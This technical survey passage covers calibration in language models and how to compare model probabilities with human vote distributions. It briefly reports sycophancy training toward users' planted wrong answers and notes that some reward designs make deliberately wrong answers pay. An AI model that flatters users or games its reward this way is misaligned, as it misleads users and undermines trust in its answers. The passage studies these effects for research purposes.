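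Base models lost their calibration on maths when they used chains of thought. A model usually cannot predict the number it will reach before it starts reasoning, so the argument for expecting calibration no longer applies. The models were mostly underconfident. For example, if 30 of 50 chains reach the same number and the other 20 scatter over different ones, the semantic confidence is 0.60, but the most common answer in such cases is almost always right. Instruction-tuned models with chains of thought were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct problems.

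Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed cause directly. They trained a small add-on to five Qwen2.5 base models so that each would immediately give the answer it would otherwise have reached, then measured the KL divergence between the model's actual answer distribution and the add-on's prediction. Across the five models and three answer styles on GSM8K, lower divergence was associated with lower calibration error. Users could run this check on unlabelled questions, but they would need access to the model's weights. The 15 data points come from one dataset, so they are modest support for a general mechanism.

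The result applies only to the top-ranked meaning. Calibrating the whole distribution would require the model to rule out far more adjustments than it could learn. The argument also assumes that the questions resemble those in the pretraining text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

### Why post-training makes models overconfident

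OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contains a well-known example of how post-training affects calibration. Its calibration curves for a multiple-choice exam, which Kalai and Vempala (2024) reprint in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, show that the model was better calibrated before reinforcement learning than after. Nakkiran and colleagues narrowed down the cause by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example replies with log loss were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), was much less well calibrated. DPO trains a model on pairs of replies, one of which people or another model rated higher.

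Suppose that, on a group of questions that a model treats alike, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, sampling A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4 gives an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while always answering A gives 0.60. The reward is therefore highest when the model gives A a probability of 1, whereas log loss is lowest when that probability is 0.6. This means that a right-or-wrong reward is not a proper scoring rule for the model's probabilities, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives this as the reason to expect overconfidence from models trained with such rewards.

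Many training recipes penalize the model by λ times its KL divergence from the starting model. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(average reward/λ), then rescales the results to sum to 1. With λ = 0.1, the difference of 0.2 in average reward between A and B adds 2 to the log odds, so a calibrated 60% becomes 92%.

Common training algorithms also push models towards extreme probabilities. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several replies to a question and raises the probability of those that earned more than the group's average. It applies the same adjustment to every token in a reply, whether or not that token mattered. According to *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026), this uniform adjustment and the way GRPO limits its updates drive token probabilities towards certainty, even in replies that are still wrong.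 In DPO, the loss keeps falling as the preferred reply becomes more probable compared with the other reply, relative to the starting model, so no finite gap minimises the loss. Log loss behaves similarly on correctly classified training examples.

Xie and colleagues compared these objectives on Qwen3-4B, whose developers had already trained it with GRPO. Fine-tuning it with log loss on training data from seven tasks reduced its average ECE on those tasks from 0.163 to 0.034, while further GRPO or DPO on the same data made its confidence less reliable. When the fine-tuning used the reference solutions for GSM8K, accuracy on that task fell from 92.5% to 83.1%, but with correct solutions that the model itself had written, it rose to 94.6%. Since the fine-tuning covered every task in the test, the result doesn't show that calibration would also improve on new tasks.

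Giving up reinforcement learning altogether lowers accuracy. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, was about 3% more accurate on average than supervised fine-tuning. But GRPO left the confidences clustered near 1, where they had started.

Some rewards do not measurably worsen calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (April 2026) gave Qwen3-8B 1 point for agreeing with a user's planted wrong answer, deducted 1 for contradicting it, and added up to half a point for confident language. After 750 training steps, the model's ECE on 1,000 multiple-choice questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 before. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the study does not establish the collapse in its title. Sahoo suggests that the model resisted the training,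 since it had corrected the planted answer in two of three prompts sampled beforehand.

Sahoo then applied matrix scaling, fitted on 200 questions. ECE fell to 0.042 for the sycophantic model and to 0.037 for a control fine-tuned on correct trivia answers. Sahoo attributes the difference to lasting damage from the reward, but the original model, without either fine-tuning, ended at 0.060, worse than both.

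### GPT-4.1's token probabilities and stated beliefs

Token probabilities in a deployed model can be far from its actual accuracy, as Poelitz and colleagues showed in September 2026. They studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 has to pick it from a set of 24 and place it. The model placed 554 pieces, 296 of them (53.4%) correctly. The researchers compared three measures of confidence in these placements: the raw probability of the token naming the piece, that probability after temperature scaling, and the probabilities the model gave when asked separately to spread its belief over all the available pieces.

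The table's skill column compares each Brier score with 0.249, the score of a constant 53.4% forecast. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right placement has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence ranks placements no better than chance.

| Confidence | Mean | ECE | Brier score | Brier skill | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 0.973 | 0.442 | 0.439 | −0.76 | 0.644 |
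| Rescaled with T = 16.5 | 0.531 | 0.157 | 0.271 | −0.09 | 0.623 |
| Stated beliefs | 0.547 | 0.152 | 0.253 | −0.02 | 0.648 |

A temperature of 16.5 is far higher than the image classifiers in earlier sections needed, which was about 1 to 2.3. When one token's logit is 10 above its only rival's, the softmax gives it a probability of 99.995%, and a temperature of 16.5 lowers that to 65%. Rescaling still left an ECE of 0.157, and the list of 20 tokens may be part of the reason. If the list contains five rivals instead of one, each with a logit 10 below the top token's, the rescaled probability is 27% instead of 65%, although the raw probability hardly changes. The result therefore depends on how many tokens are on the list, which is also why rescaling changed the AUROC here.

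Poelitz and colleagues prefer the stated beliefs, which are clearly better calibrated than the raw probabilities. The stated beliefs also have a higher AUROC than the other two, but the difference is not statistically significant. None of the three beats the constant forecast. On the 228 placements that the researchers later used in a study with human judges, the stated beliefs had an AUROC of 0.50.

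The entropy of the stated beliefs rose from 1.29 to 2.77 nats as descriptions went from overspecified to vague. It barely changed with look-alike pieces, even though they raised the error rate from 19% to 50%. When look-alikes replaced distinct pieces in the pictures of the board, the model's top choice changed on 38% of turns, and 79% of those changes were to a look-alike. The model stayed almost as confident in its new choice instead of spreading probability across the similar pieces.

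A model's stated confidence can also match its accuracy on average but be useless for judging any single answer. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to their writers' ages. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 64% confidence on average and was right 63% of the time. Claude Fable 5 stated 67% and was right 94% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 stated 88% and was right 23% of the time. For five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Lee used only three texts, and the youngest writer's was the most formal, so these percentages are weak evidence about other tasks.

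### Rewards built from proper scoring rules

If a right-or-wrong reward causes overconfidence, an obvious remedy is a reward that depends on confidence as well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model reason, answer and then state a confidence q. With c = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)².

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states a probability of q = p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² grows with p, the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability.

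The balance between the two terms is delicate. With the Brier term alone, an honest attempt earns −p(1 − p), while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0, the highest score possible. If the Brier term counts double, an honest attempt earns p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half, so deliberate failure pays on hard questions. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The table gives the accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, from which they had removed some of the documents:

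| Reward | Expected reward at honest confidence | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | p | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Brier term only | −p(1 − p) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness, Brier term doubled | p(2p − 1) | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness and Brier term | p² | 63% | 42% | 20% |

Doubling the Brier term did the most relative harm on hard questions, as the algebra predicts. Accuracy hardly changed on the BigMath dataset but fell to almost zero on DeepMath. Log loss is riskier than the Brier score because it has no upper limit, and by itself it also drove accuracy to zero.

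Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA that they had modified. With the correctness reward, accuracy was 63.0% and ECE was 0.37. With the combined reward, accuracy was 62.1%, ECE was 0.03, and the Brier score was 0.21, about 10% lower than a constant forecast would get. On six other datasets, average ECE was 0.21 with the combined reward, compared with 0.46 with the correctness reward and 0.40 for the base model. Despite this improvement, an average gap of 21 percentage points is still too large for most decisions, so users would need to recalibrate the stated probabilities on their own data.

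The same experiment shows a weakness of token probabilities in reasoning models. In the model trained for correctness alone, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an ECE of 0.36. The model has usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, so the tokens of the final answer only repeat it.

Later work found problems with the combined reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that it pushed stated confidences to the extremes and made training unstable, and that separating the calibration objective from the reasoning objective gave a wider spread of values and smoother training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this kind of training learns only from confidence values the model happens to produce. A model that nearly always writes 90 or 95 has few chances to learn that 40 would have been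 better.

Such rewards can also be derived from a quiz that lets the model abstain. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supposes that the model answers only when its confidence exceeds some threshold, and averages the reward over all thresholds between 0 and 1. The result is 2qc − q², which equals the reward of Damani and colleagues for both values of c. Emphasising some thresholds over others gives some control over the remaining errors. Tan, Lin and colleagues compared a range of such rewards and found that those punishing overconfidence more heavily generally produced less confident models.

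A reward can also act on the model's probabilities instead of a stated number. Suppose a model chooses option a with probability pₐ and earns cₐ − pₐ, where cₐ is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise. *Narrow Decision Models* shows that the expected update is then

Σₐ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ) ∇log pₐ = Σₐ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇pₐ = −½ ∇ Σₐ (pₐ − cₐ)².

The training therefore lowers the Brier score on average, even though each step uses the outcome of only one option. It suits cases where nobody learns how the other options would have turned out, such as sending a customer's message to one department. When the correct label is known, ordinary training on a proper loss is simpler.

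Jev and the open-weight model Laya are among the models whose developers state calibration as a training goal. Brom found that the models' confidence separated right from wrong answers well, with AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.96. But when Brom used English data to set a confidence threshold for Jev so that 95% of accepted answers would be right, accuracy reached that level in only 8 of 51 other language settings, so even a model trained for calibration needs to be checked on the data it will be used on.

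### Training models to sample from a requested distribution

Some users want a model's answers to follow a particular distribution, for example when they ask for a random city or a number between 1 and 10. Post-trained models do this badly and tend to repeat the same few answers. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on requests for one random number from a named distribution.

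One version of this training computes the correct probability for each next token. For example, if a model should choose a whole number from 1 to 10 uniformly at random and writes one digit per token, the first digit should be 1 with probability 0.2, because both 1 and 10 begin with it. After that 1, the model should stop or write 0 with equal probability. This version minimises the KL divergence from these targets to the model's probabilities. The other version trains on numbers sampled from the distribution, using ordinary log loss, and takes about ten times as many updates.

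Both versions cut the sampling error by a median factor of two to four, on new settings of the 24 kinds of distribution used in training and on 12 kinds the models had not seen. Changing the temperature of a model without this training never gave both valid numbers and an equally good fit. The effect carried over to requests in ordinary language. When asked for a random item such as an animal or a city, Qwen3-14B originally put 90% of its probability on an average of 3.5 first tokens. After training with exact targets, it spread that 90% over an average of 536. The main drawback was in arithmetic, where scores on GSM8K fell substantially.

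Training a model to sample from a requested distribution is a different goal from matching its confidence to its accuracy. For example, a model can learn to draw from a normal distribution on request without learning how often its answers to trivia questions are right.

### Why a calibrated model can still state falsehoods

When a calibrated model answers with 60% confidence, it is wrong 40% of the time. Kalai and Vempala make a stronger claim about base models that generate text without a prompt. They consider arbitrary facts that no rule can predict, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. Calibration here means that the model produces pieces of information about as often as they occur in the language it learned from.

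Suppose that 20% of the facts in the training text occur exactly once. A classic result in statistics, the Good–Turing estimate, says that about 20% of the facts in new text will then be ones that the training text did not contain. A calibrated model has to reserve about that much probability for statements it has never seen. It has no way to distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and false ones are vastly more numerous, so nearly all of the reserved probability goes to falsehoods. In the simplest form of the theorem, with a probability of at least 99% over training sets of n documents,

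rate of falsehoods ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

With a million documents, the last term is 0.007. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one such fact, and that no unseen statement is far more probable than the rest.

The bound doesn't explain why models invent facts that appear many times in their training text, such as the titles of well-known books, or why they make mistakes in arithmetic. Post-training could still reduce falsehoods by making the model less calibrated in this sense, which is how Kalai and Vempala interpret the change in GPT-4's curves. However, those curves measure calibration on exam questions, not in free text. The bound concerns what a model generates, so it doesn't prevent a model from stating a low and accurate confidence in an invented lunch.

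## Comparing model probabilities with human disagreement

Calibration tests usually compare a model's answer with a single correct label. In many datasets, that label is the majority vote of a few annotators, even if the minority had good reasons for its choice. For one question in the ChaosNLI dataset, 100 people read a description of a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute and judged whether it follows that the person is falling to safety. Half answered yes, and half answered that the text doesn't settle it. Some researchers therefore compare a model's probabilities with the share of people who chose each answer.

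### Datasets with many votes per item

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduces ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human votes on each of 4,645 items. For 3,113 of these, taken from the older datasets SNLI and MNLI, people read a context and judged whether a statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Nie and colleagues chose SNLI and MNLI items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, so people disagree about them more than about typical ones. To screen out careless annotators, they mixed in items with almost unanimous answers and blocked anyone who got fewer than 75% of those right.

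The best-known counterpart for images is CIFAR-10H, which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. It has about 50 human votes for each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. Most of these photographs are easy for people to classify. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) gives more than 80% of them an uncertainty score below 0.1 and concludes that the original labels mostly capture the votes well.

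### Three measures to replace ECE

Because ECE treats an exact copy of the vote shares as underconfident, Baan and colleagues propose three other measures for data on which people disagree. Write f(x) for the model's probabilities on item x, π(x) for the vote shares and H for entropy:

EntCE(x) = H(f(x)) − H(π(x))

RankCS = (1/N) Σₙ [f(xₙ) and π(xₙ) put all the options in the same order]

DistCE(x) = ½ Σₖ |fₖ(x) − πₖ(x)|

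The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. DistCE is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for those with no option in common. Suppose the votes split (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the model outputs (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). The options rank in the same order, but the model's probabilities are too concentrated, so EntCE is −0.33 nats. DistCE is 0.30. If the model outputs (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) instead, EntCE is zero, but the ranking is wrong and DistCE rises to 0.40.

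Baan and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a language model that they had fine-tuned on SNLI, on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. They compared its original probabilities with temperature-scaled ones and with an exact copy of the vote shares:

| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with T = 2 | Copy of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority vote | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
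| RankCS | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average size of EntCE | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Average DistCE | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The exact copy has the worst ECE of the three. Temperature scaling removed most of RoBERTa's ECE but only a small part of its distance from the human votes. Baan and colleagues chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on the test items, so these figures are a best case for reducing ECE this way. Scaling left fewer items with very large errors, but also fewer with almost no error, because a single temperature lowers the model's confidence even where people agree. The average entropy error went from −0.26 to +0.12, so the model became more uncertain than people on average.

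Baan and colleagues estimated how small the errors could realistically be by drawing 20 of the 100 votes on each item and treating the vote shares as a model's output. These samples rarely had the large errors that were common for RoBERTa, with or without rescaling. The comparison slightly favours the samples because their 20 votes are also among the 100 used to score them.

DistCE is a proper scoring rule, as Baan and colleagues describe it, only when the vote shares are known precisely. With a single vote per item, DistCE, unlike log loss, has the same flaw as the absolute-difference penalty for rain forecasts, and rewards a model for putting all its probability on the majority answer. DistCE therefore needs many votes per item.

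### Fitting the temperature to votes

Suppose people split 70/30 between two labels, and a model gives the majority label a logit 4 higher than the other. If the target is the majority vote, a lower temperature always reduces the loss on this item. If the target is the vote shares, the loss is lowest when the scaled gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, which requires a temperature of 4.7. Ambiguous items like this one therefore lower the fitted temperature when the targets are majority votes and raise it when they are vote shares.

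Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H, the best temperature was 2.03 when fitted to majority votes and 3.18 when fitted to vote shares. They then calculated ECE against labels drawn at random from the votes, which compares the model's confidence with how often a random annotator would agree with it. ECE was 0.043 with the first temperature and 0.015 with the second. Fitting more parameters to the majority votes didn't help. Dirichlet calibration, which adjusts all the logits together, had an ECE of 0.045 when fitted to majority votes and 0.013 when fitted to vote shares.

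One randomly chosen vote per image was enough to fit the temperature, which came out at 3.17 and gave an ECE of 0.015. This works because the expected log loss on a random vote equals the cross-entropy against the vote shares, and with 5,000 images the random differences average out. Anyone collecting new labels for temperature scaling can therefore ask one person per item, provided different people label different items.

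Tao and colleagues also report the log loss of RoBERTa-Large against the votes in ChaosNLI. Subtracting the average entropy of the votes turns this loss into a KL divergence. That entropy is about 0.65 nats, which follows from the KL divergence that Nie and colleagues report for giving all three answers the same probability. The results are approximate:

| Prediction | KL divergence from the votes (nats) |
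|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, uncorrected | 0.73 |
| Equal probabilities for all three answers | 0.45 |
| RoBERTa-Large, temperature fitted to majority votes | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa-Large, temperature fitted to vote shares | 0.21 |
| RoBERTa-Large, Dirichlet calibration fitted to vote shares | 0.19 |
| Votes of another 100 people | 0.04 |

The last figure comes from Nie and colleagues, who had a separate group label 200 items from each part of the dataset. They also found that all nine models they tested were further from the votes on the MNLI items than if they had given every label equal probability. Overconfidence seems to be the main reason, since the table shows that even a temperature fitted to majority votes removes two thirds of RoBERTa's divergence. Fitting to vote shares reduces the divergence only a little more. Most of the remaining divergence is error on individual items, which a single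 temperature can't correct.

Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, reports a larger benefit from using vote shares. Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary labels on a validation set and another to vote shares on half of the test items, then compared the two on the other half. The gap in the table is the difference between their Brier scores against the vote shares:

| Test items | Models, smallest to largest | Gap |
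|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 | 0.002, 0.003, 0.003 |
| ChaosNLI, from SNLI | DistilBERT, BERT-base, BERT-large | 0.045, 0.050, 0.053 |
| ChaosNLI, from MNLI | DistilBERT, BERT-base, BERT-large | 0.134, 0.119, 0.074 |

The temperature fitted to vote shares was higher in all nine cases, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48. Isotonic regression also gave a positive gap in every case.

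The large gaps on ChaosNLI probably come partly from a change of items, as well as from the type of label. The validation set was separate from ChaosNLI, whose items are unusually hard. For DistilBERT on the MNLI items, the temperature fitted to ordinary labels gave an ECE of 0.241 against the majority vote, while the one fitted to vote shares gave 0.041. A temperature fitted to majority votes on similar items should also have given a low ECE, so the change of items must explain much of the gap. Tao and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same items for both kinds of label.

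Dogah also suggests that the gap grows with model size, but the evidence is weak. The order reverses on the MNLI items. On the SNLI items, the largest model was right only 53% of the time, compared with 75% for the smallest, so the models differ in accuracy as well as size.

In some tasks, calibrating a model for accuracy and matching its probabilities to human answers require opposite corrections. Lan, Frassinelli and Plank (2024), in *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement*, studied questions about photographs that ten people had each answered in their own words. The usual accuracy measure for this dataset gives full marks to any answer that at least three of the ten people gave, so a model can be fully right with an answer that only 30% of people chose. BEiT3, the stronger of the two models they tested, was underconfident by this standard. A temperature of 0.6 reduced its ECE from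 0.094 to 0.039 but raised the KL divergence between the human answers and its probabilities from 1.70 to 3.23. A temperature of 2 lowered the divergence to 0.65.

The temperature of 2 depends on how Lan and colleagues defined the human distribution. They gave each distinct answer the average confidence of the people who gave it, so an answer from eight confident people counted the same as one from a single confident person. They also left out questions on which everyone agreed. Both choices make the human distribution flatter and favour a high temperature. The best temperature for matching vote shares could be lower.

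### Average calibration and errors on single items

For questions with two possible answers, Leznik (2026) proposes a version of ECE that accepts vote shares as labels, in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*. It sorts items into bins by the model's probability of "yes" and compares averages:

SMECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |prob(b) − share(b)|

Here prob(b) is the model's average probability of "yes" in bin b, and share(b) is the average share of people who said yes. If every label is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to ordinary ECE for the probability of "yes". In a simulation, Leznik gave a model the exact probabilities. Its SMECE was zero, but its ECE stayed at about 0.115 regardless of the number of examples, because the simulation made the labels for ECE by rounding each probability to 0 or 1, much as a majority vote does. If the labels were random draws from the probabilities, ECE would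 approach zero as the number of examples grew, and the only benefit of SMECE would be less noise.

Like ordinary calibration measures, SMECE can miss errors on individual items. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 for two photographs, and the shares of people who say yes are 0.9 and 0.3. The average share is 0.6, so SMECE is zero, but the model is wrong by 0.3 on both.

Collecting two votes on each item can expose errors in a model's predicted shares. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of people would say yes to each of two photographs, but the true shares are 90% and 30%. If the model were right, two random people would agree 52% of the time. With the true shares, they agree 70% of the time on average. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) trains models to predict both answers, with the first given as input when predicting the second. If the first answer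 changes the prediction of the second, the model lacked some information about how people would respond. On CIFAR-10H, this method estimated the model's errors better than several existing ones.

Pairs of votes can also measure, without any special training, how far a model's probabilities are from people's votes. The method codes each vote as 1 for yes and 0 for no, subtracts each from the model's probability, and multiplies the two differences. As with rankECE, chance errors cancel out, so the average product over many items estimates the average squared gap between the model's probability and the true share of yes votes. In the example with two photographs, the expected product is 0.09, which is 0.3 squared.

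### Predicting the next word

Disagreement is greater when people can answer with any word. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, used 2,687 openings of English passages, each of which about 40 people had continued with one word. They estimated each model's distribution by sampling whole words, then computed the total variation distance from the human answers:

| Source of the predictions | Average distance from human answers |
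|---|---|
| Other half of the human answers | 0.42 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 | 0.64 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), asked 40 separate times | 0.76 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), asked for a list of 40 words | 0.82 |

The distance between the two halves of the human answers is large because each half has only about 20 answers, often spread over many words. The models were still clearly further from the human answers than the halves were from each other. Ilia and Aziz had to replace about 60% of GPT-2's distributions with human ones before its distances looked like those between people. GPT-2 did worst where people's answers varied most. Grouping words by part of speech or meaning gave a similar pattern, so the choice between synonyms doesn't explain the gap.

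ECE would have led to the opposite conclusion. With the original passage's next word as the right answer, GPT-2 had an ECE of 0.02 and the human shares had one of 0.14. Halving GPT-2's temperature raised its ECE to 0.35 but slightly reduced its distance from people, from 0.64 to 0.61. ChatGPT's results fit the earlier evidence that post-training concentrates probability on a few answers, but ChatGPT also differed from the other models in other ways. All of these models are now old, so the gap may be a different size in current ones.

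### Whether models and people are uncertain about the same items

A model can have the right amount of uncertainty overall but be uncertain about the wrong items. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025) tested this in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* by correlating the entropy of a model's output with the entropy of people's votes across images. The highest correlations they found were 0.24 on CIFAR-10H and 0.35 on ImageNet-16H, a set of noisy photographs in 16 categories, though they had expected a strong correlation. On a third dataset, the correlation was almost zero.

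The correlation may be weak partly because ImageNet-16H and the third dataset have only about four to six votes per image, which makes the vote shares less accurate. A better temperature is unlikely to help. When there are only two options, changing the temperature never changes which items the model is more uncertain about.

Training on vote shares can bring model probabilities closer to human disagreement. When Mendes and colleagues used vote shares as training labels, the correlations rose to 0.34 and 0.47. Peterson and colleagues had found that image classifiers lacked human-like uncertainty until they were trained on the full distribution of votes. For text, *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models* (Falk and Lapesa, 2025) reports that a RoBERTa model trained on vote shares about morals and values matched human variation better than one trained on majority votes.

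The widest comparison for language models is *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, which Moore, Roberts and colleagues published in May 2026. They tested 15 open base models and their instruction-tuned versions, all with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They computed many measures of uncertainty from the logits, such as the entropy over the answer letters, and correlated each with the entropy of human answers.

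The correlations were generally positive but weak to moderate, and they varied by model and task. They were clearest on 421 general-knowledge questions that older adults had answered. On questions about preferences, such as what might protect you from the sun at the beach, they were consistent but very weak. When models had to write an answer instead of choosing one, almost no model measure was related to people's response times, the only human measure available for that task. Larger models were not more humanlike in their uncertainty.

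On the multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, instruction tuning made model probabilities match human disagreement less closely on nearly every measure and worsened calibration on many measures. The two can decline together because both get worse when a model puts too much probability on one answer. However, instruction tuning improved some calibration measures for written answers.

Moore and colleagues also trained a linear regression on each layer's activations (the numbers the layer computes) to predict human uncertainty, measured as the entropy of people's answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the best layer's predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with human entropy on held-out questions. The best measure based on the model's logits had a correlation of 0.32.

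This comparison favours the activations, because the regression on them was fitted to human answers, while the logit measures were not fitted at all. The correlations also differ in type, Pearson for the activations and Spearman for the logits. A fairer test would also train a regression on the logits. The result does show that the activations contain information that helps predict which questions divide people, but that information could be the question's topic or difficulty rather than the model's own uncertainty.

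### What a 60/40 vote can hide

Suppose 60% of people choose answer A and 40% choose B. Perhaps everyone is certain but two groups disagree, or perhaps everyone wavers and would choose A 60% of the time. Many mixtures of these cases give the same vote:

| People behind the 60/40 vote | Chance that one person gives the same answer twice | Average entropy of one person's answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|
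| 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 100% | 0 |
| Half choose A 90% of the time, half choose it 30% of the time | 70% | 0.47 |
| Everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 52% | 0.67 |

In all three cases, the entropy of the vote is 0.67 nats. It splits into two parts:

entropy of the vote = average entropy of one person's answer + average KL divergence of each person from the group

The first part is individual uncertainty and the second is disagreement between people. In the middle row, they are 0.47 and 0.20.

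A model that outputs (0.6, 0.4) predicts a random person's answer correctly in all three cases, but it describes a typical person's uncertainty only in the last. So a close match with vote shares doesn't show that a model is uncertain in the way a person is. ChaosNLI can't separate the two parts because each vote is a forced choice, with uncertain annotators instructed to "just choose the best category".

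Asking the same people again is the most direct way to tell the cases apart. If p is the probability that a given person chooses A, the rate of repeated answers is

1 − 2μ(1 − μ) + 2 Var(p),

where μ is the average of p over people and Var(p) is its variance. A 60/40 vote with a repeat rate of 70% therefore implies a variance of 0.09, or a standard deviation of 0.3 between people. With 100 people, the standard error of the repeat rate is about 5 percentage points, so one item is enough to distinguish the first row from the last. However, people who remember their first answer may simply repeat it, which makes them look more certain than they are. A long delay between the two rounds reduces this problem.

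Confidence ratings can be collected in a single round of questions. In the photograph questions that Lan and colleagues studied, each person also said whether they were confident in their answer, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no", which the researchers coded as 1, 0.5 and 0.01. Among questions with any disagreement, the third with the highest confidence had an average score of 0.98, yet the ten people answering each question still gave about three different answers. The third with the lowest confidence had an average score of 0.64 and almost five different answers. People therefore tend to disagree more when they are individually less confident, but they can also disagree when nearly all of them are confident. Some of the different answers may just be different wordings.

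Ratings have their own calibration problem, since one person may answer "maybe" where another, equally confident, would answer "yes". Asking each person to spread probability over the options gives more detail. Tao and colleagues mention CIFAR-10S, a companion to CIFAR-10H in which every annotator provided such distributions.

Response times don't rely on people's judgement of their own certainty. People usually take longer to answer when they are unsure, so a split vote should come with fast answers if people are sure of different answers, and slow ones if they are wavering. Long questions also take longer to read, so response times should be compared between questions of similar length. Moore and colleagues use average response time as a measure of individual uncertainty and the entropy of the votes as a measure of group uncertainty. In nearly every model, the activations predicted the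 entropy better than they predicted response times. The researchers suggest that models may resemble groups of people more than individuals. But response times may simply be harder to predict, because they also depend on reading speed and question length.

### How many votes are enough

The standard error of a vote share p based on n votes is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true share of 60%, it is 22 percentage points with 5 votes, 11 with 20, and 5 with 100. The minority answer wins 32% of the time with 5 votes and about 2% of the time with 100. Majorities were similarly unstable in ChaosNLI, where all the SNLI and MNLI items originally had a three-to-two or similarly narrow majority. New votes changed the majority answer for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items.

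Too few votes also distort the measures. With three options and n votes, even a model with exactly the right probabilities has an average KL divergence of about 1/n nats from the observed shares, or 0.2 with 5 votes and 0.01 with 100. The entropy of the observed shares is too low by about the same amount, so people look more certain than they are.

The number of human votes needed per item depends on the purpose. About 100 are reasonable for judging a model on individual items, and 20 give only a rough picture. Two are enough to measure the average squared distance over a large dataset, and one is enough to fit a temperature. With a budget of 5,000 votes, one vote on each of 5,000 items gives a good temperature, while 100 votes on each of 50 items give accurate vote shares for only those 50.

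More votes reduce chance error but don't make the annotators more representative. Baan and colleagues caution that even a single set of votes can combine subpopulations whose own distributions look nothing like the average. In the study by Moore and colleagues, only older adults answered the general-knowledge questions, and younger people might well be unsure about different ones. If a dataset keeps an anonymous identifier for each annotator, researchers can look for such groups by comparing how people who disagree on one item answered the others.

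## Scoring models against human choices with fitted KL divergence

Psychologists test children's language by saying a word or a sentence and recording which picture each child picks or looks at. Over many children, these records give a human response distribution for every trial. Tan and colleagues compare models with such data from children and adults in DevBench, which has seven tasks:

| Task | What people do | Options | Comparison with models |
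|---|---|---|---|
| Looking-while-listening | Hear a word and look at two pictures | 2 | Fitted KL divergence |
| Visual vocabulary | Hear a word and choose a picture | 4 | Fitted KL divergence |
| TROG (Test for Reception of Grammar) | Hear a sentence and choose a picture | 4 | Fitted KL divergence |
| Winoground | Match pictures with captions that differ in word order | 2 | Fitted KL divergence |
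| Word association | Say which word a cue brings to mind | Open | Fitted KL divergence |
| Visual object categorisation | View pictures from several categories | None | Correlation |
| THINGS | Judge how similar objects are | None | Correlation |

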